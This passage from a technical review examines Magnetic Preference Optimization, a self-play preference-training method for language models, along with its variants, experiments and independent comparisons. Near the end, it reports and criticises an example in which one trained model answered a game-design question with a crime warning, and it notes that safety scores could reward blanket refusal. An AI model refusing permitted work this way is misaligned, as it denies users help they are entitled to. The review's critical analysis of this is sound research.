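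Using the current policy as a moving opponent would need no extra memory, since it is already loaded and could generate both responses. Liu and colleagues specify this in COMAL, whose inner loop recomputes the payoffs against the current policy at every step. But their objection to MPO concerns the exact solutions its theorem requires, and no published work appears to discuss MPO's frozen opponent.

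### Moving the penalty into the reward

Wang and colleagues also tested a variant called MPO-RT, for "reward transformation". It removes the α KL(π‖μ) term from the objective and subtracts a penalty from the reward instead:

reward = P(y ≻ y′) − α log(π(y)/μ(y))

The subtracted term, averaged over responses from π, equals α KL(π‖μ). The two variants are equivalent in theory, for the same reason that magnetic mirror descent is equivalent to mirror descent on the regularized game. Standard RLHF also usually puts its penalty in the reward.

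Wang and colleagues trained Gemma-2B for three rounds on PKU-SafeRLHF prompts and scored its responses with a public cost model, where a lower cost means a safer response. MPO reduced the cost from 6.37 to −11.38, while MPO-RT reduced it only to −4.81, barely better than the −4.18 from MPO without self-play. MPO-RT also improved less from round to round on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of general ability.

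MPO used α = 0.2 and MPO-RT used α = 0.02, so the two runs were solving different regularized games, and the comparison does not isolate the effect of where the penalty is placed. But MPO-RT's weaker penalty should let the policy move further from the magnet, so it does not obviously explain the smaller improvement.

Noise is a more likely explanation. MPO computes its penalty from full next-token distributions, while MPO-RT uses only the probability of the one response it sampled. Small differences at each token add up over a long response. If the log-ratio averages 0.1 per token over a 200-token response, the total is 20, and the penalty is 0.4 even with α = 0.02. That is large compared with a win probability between 0 and 1, and it varies from one response to the next.

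### Nested optimization

Zhou and colleagues object more broadly that methods like MPO define each update as the solution of an optimization problem, but in practice take only a few gradient steps towards it. The resulting errors can accumulate over many updates, and the theory usually leaves them out. Chen and colleagues add that taking more gradient steps reduces the error but requires more computation. They say this problem affects MPO, Nash-MD, SPPO and almost all other earlier work on preference games.

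MPO approximates at two levels. Gradient steps approximate each update, and a series of updates approximates the solution for each magnet. The general-prompt experiment divides 30,000 prompts over four rounds, so each round has 7,500 prompts, or about 117 batches of 64. With α = 0.3 and the annealed step size, 117 exact updates would shrink the initial error to about one ten-millionth of its size. Any error beyond that therefore comes mainly from replacing each exact update with four gradient steps on noisy samples. The theorem in MPO's appendix requires the solutions to become more accurate from round to round, but nothing in the algorithm ensures this.

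EGPO, the method of Zhou and colleagues, avoids the inner problem by taking single gradient steps on a squared loss. For policies stored as tables, these steps match the theoretical update exactly if the training pairs are sampled uniformly from all possible responses. Most possible responses are meaningless text, so for language models Zhou and colleagues instead sample from the current policy with extra randomness. With this sampling, EGPO's update is also approximate.

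The MPO paper offers some evidence that the single-step form helps. A single-step version of Nash-MD beat a policy-gradient version in 70% to 71% of comparisons. But the policy-gradient version came from a different software library, so nesting may not account for the whole difference.

### Two anchors in Nash Prox

Tiapkin and colleagues keep a moving magnet but change how it moves. Their method, Nash Prox, penalizes the current policy's distance from both a fixed reference policy and a target policy. The reference policy limits how far training can drift from the original model, while the target policy follows the current policy and stabilizes training. Both responses in each pair come from the current policy, so the opponent changes at every step.

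Instead of copying the whole model every T_k steps, Nash Prox moves the target's parameters a small fraction κ of the way towards the current policy's after each step:

new target = (1 − κ) · old target + κ · current policy

This is an exponential moving average, which corresponds roughly to copying the model every 1/κ steps. It removes the abrupt change in the objective that each copy causes, but requires keeping a second reference policy.

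The second anchor also has a theoretical purpose. Tiapkin and colleagues analyze self-play for policies with shared parameters, as in a neural network, where changing the probability of one response can change the probabilities of others. Their proof for plain self-play needs a sufficiently strong penalty, because the best reply changes as the policy changes. Adding a penalty for moving away from the previous solution removes that requirement, and the target is still the regularized equilibrium.

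Tiapkin and colleagues tested Nash Prox on Gemma-3-4B, with a larger Gemma model that was not used in training as the judge. Nash Prox beat Online IPO, a self-play method that uses only the fixed reference, in 56.3% of comparisons, with a margin of error of 1.7 percentage points. The main difference between the two methods is that Nash Prox adds a moving reference, so the result suggests that a moving reference can help even when the target is the regularized equilibrium. They did not test MPO, and they left out Nash-MD and EGPO because they estimated that each configuration would take about 1,000 GPU-hours.

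## Results, an outside test and uptake

In automated tests, MPO made a small language model much safer and slightly improved the general ability of a larger one. But Wang and colleagues did not compare it with SPPO or Nash-MD on language models. In an independent test, Zhou and colleagues found that MPO performed about as well as Nash-MD and slightly worse than EGPO. Later papers cite MPO, but few build on it.

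### Safety experiments

Wang and colleagues started with Gemma-2B, a small open model that Google released in 2024, and fine-tuned it on Alpaca, a public set of instructions and responses. They then trained it with MPO on prompts from two safety datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF and the harmlessness part of Anthropic's HH dialogues. Each of the three rounds of self-play used a third of the prompts.

The public cost model from the MPO-RT comparison scored the results (lower scores are safer). GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, also compared each trained model's answers to safety questions in eight categories with the starting model's answers.

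| | Cost, PKU-SafeRLHF | Cost, HH-Harmless | GPT-4o prefers trained model | GPT-4o prefers starting model | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 6.37 | 11.33 | – | – | – |
| After round 1 | −3.76 | 4.93 | 51.8% | 21.7% | 26.5% |
| After round 2 | −8.96 | −0.87 | 69.9% | 10.8% | 19.3% |
| After round 3 | −11.38 | −3.86 | 79.5% | 9.6% | 10.9% |
| Without self-play | −4.18 | 6.41 | 30.1% | 15.7% | 54.2% |

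The GPT-4o percentages are consistent with a test of only 83 questions, in which the final model had 66 wins, 8 losses and 9 ties. The margin of error on its win rate would then be about nine percentage points, which is still small compared with the improvement.

Costs were still falling in the third round, by 2.42 on PKU-SafeRLHF and 2.99 on HH-Harmless. Training therefore stopped before the policy had settled, so these runs cannot show whether the last policy converges.

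The cost model is only partly independent of the MPO work. It comes from Safe RLHF, a 2023 project co-authored by Yaodong Yang, the MPO paper's corresponding author. Yang also helped create the PKU safety data. Wang and colleagues did not use the cost model in training, but the dataset behind their preference model, judging by its name, includes PKU safety data, so the two models may share biases.

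A low cost also does not mean a response is useful, since a model could be harmless by refusing every request. Wang and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to consider helpfulness and detail but to prioritize harmlessness. They do not report helpfulness or needless refusals separately for the safety models.

### What self-play and the moving reference contribute

The run without self-play used as many prompts as all three rounds of self-play together, but it did only slightly better than the first round on PKU-SafeRLHF and worse on HH-Harmless. Wang and colleagues conclude that a model trained against a fixed opponent overfits to that opponent, and that self-play is necessary to prevent this.

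The GPT-4o results do not fit that explanation well. If the fixed opponent was the starting model, overfitting to it should produce a model that beats it easily, but GPT-4o judged more than half of the comparisons to be ties. The model could have overfitted to the preference model's judgments of responses against that opponent, which differ from GPT-4o's, but it may also have changed too little.

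The penalty could explain why. If the reference also stayed fixed, the penalty held the model near its starting point throughout. With α = 0.2, the exact solution for a fixed opponent and reference can change the odds between two responses by a factor of at most e⁵, or about 150. Each round of self-play allows another change of that size, so three rounds allow a factor of up to about three million. A run with a weaker penalty but no self-play would help distinguish between the two explanations.

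A second ablation kept the reference fixed throughout training, and this version did much worse than standard MPO. Wang and colleagues take this to confirm that a fixed reference leads only to the regularized equilibrium. But a fixed reference also limits how far the model can move, and they did not measure how close either version came to any equilibrium.

They also replaced the KL penalty on each update with clipping, which PPO uses to keep updates small. Clipping removes the incentive to change a token's probability further once it has moved by more than a set proportion. This version did worse than the one with the KL penalty.

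### General ability

For the general experiment, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3-8B on a public instruction dataset and then ran four rounds of MPO on 30,000 prompts from five collections. The table shows the model's scores on Open LLM Leaderboard v2, Hugging Face's set of six benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Starting model | After four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 41.63 | 42.97 |
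| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 48.54 | 51.38 |
| Math Hard | 4.87 | 5.06 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 28.95 | 30.54 |
| MUSR (multistep reasoning about stories) | 42.32 | 40.87 |
| MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge) | 32.64 | 32.85 |
| Average | 33.16 | 33.95 |

The average rose by 0.79 points, of which 0.59 came in the first round. BBH accounts for about 60% of the net gain, while MUSR fell by 1.45 points. Wang and colleagues give no margins of error, so some of the smaller changes may be noise.

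The researchers also tested the model on MixEval-Hard, a 2024 benchmark that combines real user queries with questions from older benchmarks. Its scores correlate at 0.96 with ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between pairs of responses. The model's overall score rose in every round of MPO, with large gains in programming and physical common sense. Social reasoning improved little after the second round, and reading comprehension on BoolQ declined slightly. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Gemma-2B, its overall score also rose in every round.

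On the same benchmark, MPO beat both PPO and iterative DPO. Iterative DPO repeatedly generates several responses to each prompt, uses a reward model to choose among them, and trains on the resulting preferences. It did better with eight responses per prompt than with four, but MPO still beat it.

All three methods started from the same model and used the same data. The two baselines' reward model was also about as accurate as MPO's preference model, scoring 66.1% on RewardBench's hard chat comparisons against 66.7%. But Wang and colleagues mostly ran the baselines with default settings, so more tuning might have narrowed the gap.

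Both baselines learn from Bradley-Terry reward models, so MPO's lead over them is evidence that combining a preference model with self-play helps, but it doesn't isolate the effect of last-iterate convergence.

### Missing comparisons

Testing MPO's main claim would require comparing it with other methods for preference games, but Wang and colleagues did not run Nash-MD, SPO or SPPO on a language model. SPPO would be an especially useful baseline because MPO's published training loop, with its frozen opponent, closely resembles it.

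The MPO paper does not report a duality gap for any language model. Its only measurements of the gap come from Kuhn poker, a simplified three-card poker game, where the last policies of standard deep reinforcement learning methods converged poorly. This illustrates the problem MPO addresses, but it does not show that an MPO-trained language model is close to equilibrium.

Wang and colleagues did not train a new model specifically to beat the final one. Doing so would have given a lower bound on the gap, even though nobody can search all possible opponents of a language model for the strongest.

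### The test by Zhou and colleagues

Zhou and colleagues compared MPO with Nash-MD and EGPO. They fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B, another small Google model from 2024, to judge pairs of responses, and treated its judgements as the true preferences. They used this model both to guide training and to judge the results, so the test measures success in the preference game, not agreement with people.

A second copy of Gemma-2-2B, fine-tuned on Alpaca, was both the starting model and the reference. Zhou and colleagues trained it with each method for ten epochs on PKU-SafeRLHF prompts, with responses of at most 64 tokens. They saved the model after each epoch and kept the two versions from each method with the highest win rates against the reference. They then compared these versions with one another, using ten responses to each of 100 test prompts.

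The baselines included two forms of online IPO, which trains on a squared loss. Online IPO 1 draws its training pairs almost uniformly from plausible responses, and online IPO 2 draws them from the current policy. Nash-MD-PG is a policy-gradient version of Nash-MD.

| Method | Win rate against the reference model | MPO's win rate against this method | Highest win rate of any other method against it |
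|---|---|---|---|
| EGPO | 76.9%, 77.4% | 46.9–49.4% | 49.4%, 47.9% |
| Nash-MD | 72.8%, 72.9% | 50.8–53.6% | 56.0%, 55.4% |
| Online IPO 1 | 72.8%, 71.8% | 52.8–54.8% | 57.4%, 57.9% |
| MPO | 71.9%, 70.2% | – | 52.1%, 53.1% |
| Online IPO 2 | 66.8%, 66.3% | 57.2–59.2% | 66.2%, 66.2% |
| Nash-MD-PG | 55.2%, 55.1% | 66.8–68.9% | 73.8%, 74.2% |

MPO comes fourth by win rate against the reference model and second by the last column, which is closer to what an equilibrium requires because an equilibrium policy must win at least half the time even against its strongest opponent. EGPO beat the better version of MPO in 52.1% of comparisons and the better version of Nash-MD in 55.4%. This implies duality gaps of at least 0.04 for MPO and 0.11 for Nash-MD, though an opponent trained specifically to beat either model might reveal much larger gaps.

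MPO's advantage over Nash-MD and its deficit against EGPO are small for the size of the test, at about three percentage points each. The margin of error would be up to about that much if all 1,000 comparisons between two models were independent, and it could be larger because each prompt supplies ten comparisons.

Nash-MD did better than MPO against the reference model but lost to MPO head to head. Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign of non-transitive preferences, but the result doesn't show that, because it can also happen when a single score ranks every response. Suppose the higher-scoring response always wins. One model always gives a response slightly better than the reference's, while another gives a much better response 60% of the time and a terrible one otherwise. The first model beats the reference every time and the second only 60% of the time, yet the second beats the first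 60% of the time.

MPO's progress was also uneven. Its win rate against the reference model stayed between 57% and 59% for six epochs, jumped to 71.9% in the seventh, and fell to 66.3% by the tenth. Nash-MD rose more steadily and finished at 72.9%. The decline counts against MPO because the quality of its last policy is its main selling point. But it does not prove that MPO was moving away from equilibrium, because an equilibrium policy need not have the highest win rate against any particular opponent.

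Several differences besides the algorithms could have affected the results. EGPO, Nash-MD and online IPO 1 generated their training pairs at a higher temperature than MPO, which makes responses more varied. EGPO also takes trial steps, so equal numbers of epochs do not mean equal computation.

Zhou and colleagues published two sets of sample responses, which suggest that their judge may favor cautious responses. In one example, the user asks how to design the escape from a robbed convenience store in a game. MPO's model generated ideas for game mechanics, whereas EGPO's model generated a warning that robbing a store is a crime and a suggestion to design a puzzle game instead. Zhou and colleagues present such warnings as a strength, but many users would find this one unhelpful.

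They excluded SPPO because its developers did not design it for the regularized game. Their test therefore does not show whether MPO does better than SPPO on a language model.

EGPO's lead may also depend on the training setup. In *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026) retrained EGPO, Nash-MD and online IPO from the same starting model. They counted a response as a win only if a judge preferred it and a cost model rated it safer, and they averaged the win rates over the worst 12.5% of prompts. On randomly chosen prompts, EGPO scored 27.9%, online IPO 27.1% and Nash-MD 22.9%. On three other groups of prompts, EGPO beat Nash-MD but did worse than online IPO. The EGPO model that Zhou and colleagues had released scored only 4.8% on the random prompts, which shows how much results can vary between setups. The comparison did not include MPO.

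### Citations, code and the shared acronym

Most papers that cite MPO mention it only briefly. The main exceptions are theoretical papers on last-iterate convergence, such as COMAL, which discuss its guarantees. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) lists MPO among eight methods for finding equilibria, but gives EGPO as its example of a strong last-iterate guarantee.

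Some descriptions of MPO are inaccurate. Horwitz and colleagues write that Nash-MD, MPO and EGPO all target the regularized equilibrium, but MPO targets the equilibrium of the original game. They also group MPO with methods built on the IPO loss, although its published algorithm uses REINFORCE.

More recently, Nan, Li and colleagues (2026) addressed a different problem in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*. They cite a 2025 paper by Wang and others, presumably the MPO paper, among studies of how quickly algorithms solve a known game. They argue that in practice a model learns about preferences only from the responses it selects for comparison, and may never try the ones that would expose its weaknesses.

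Nan and colleagues used INPO as the baseline from this family in their experiments. With a quarter of the default penalty and a step size eight times as large, INPO's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, fell from 53.7% to 30.2%, below the starting model's 34.8%. MPO's moving reference is meant to make such a small penalty unnecessary, so this setting would be a natural test of it, but they did not include MPO.

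Limited access to code may be one reason researchers rarely test MPO. Wang and colleagues built it on the public Safe RLHF code but do not link to their implementation, and no public repository is easy to find. Zhou and colleagues received unpublished code and had to modify it slightly to support general preferences instead of Bradley-Terry models, so it is unclear whether they had the version used in the published experiments.

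Nash-MD is easier to try because TRL, a popular open-source training library, includes a trainer for it, though Zhou and colleagues had to fix an error in version 0.13.0 that made the trainer sample from the wrong policy in some setups. They released their code for EGPO, and Horwitz and colleagues downloaded the trained model from Hugging Face. None of these papers reports that anyone has used MPO to train a publicly released model.

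*Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* (Alfano, Sapora and colleagues, 2025) also uses the acronym MPO, but for Mirror Preference Optimization, a separate family of training objectives that is also derived from mirror descent. Alfano, Sapora and colleagues search this family automatically for objectives that suit particular kinds of preference data, such as data of mixed quality. Both MPO papers appeared at major machine learning conferences in 2025, so the two methods are easy to confuse.
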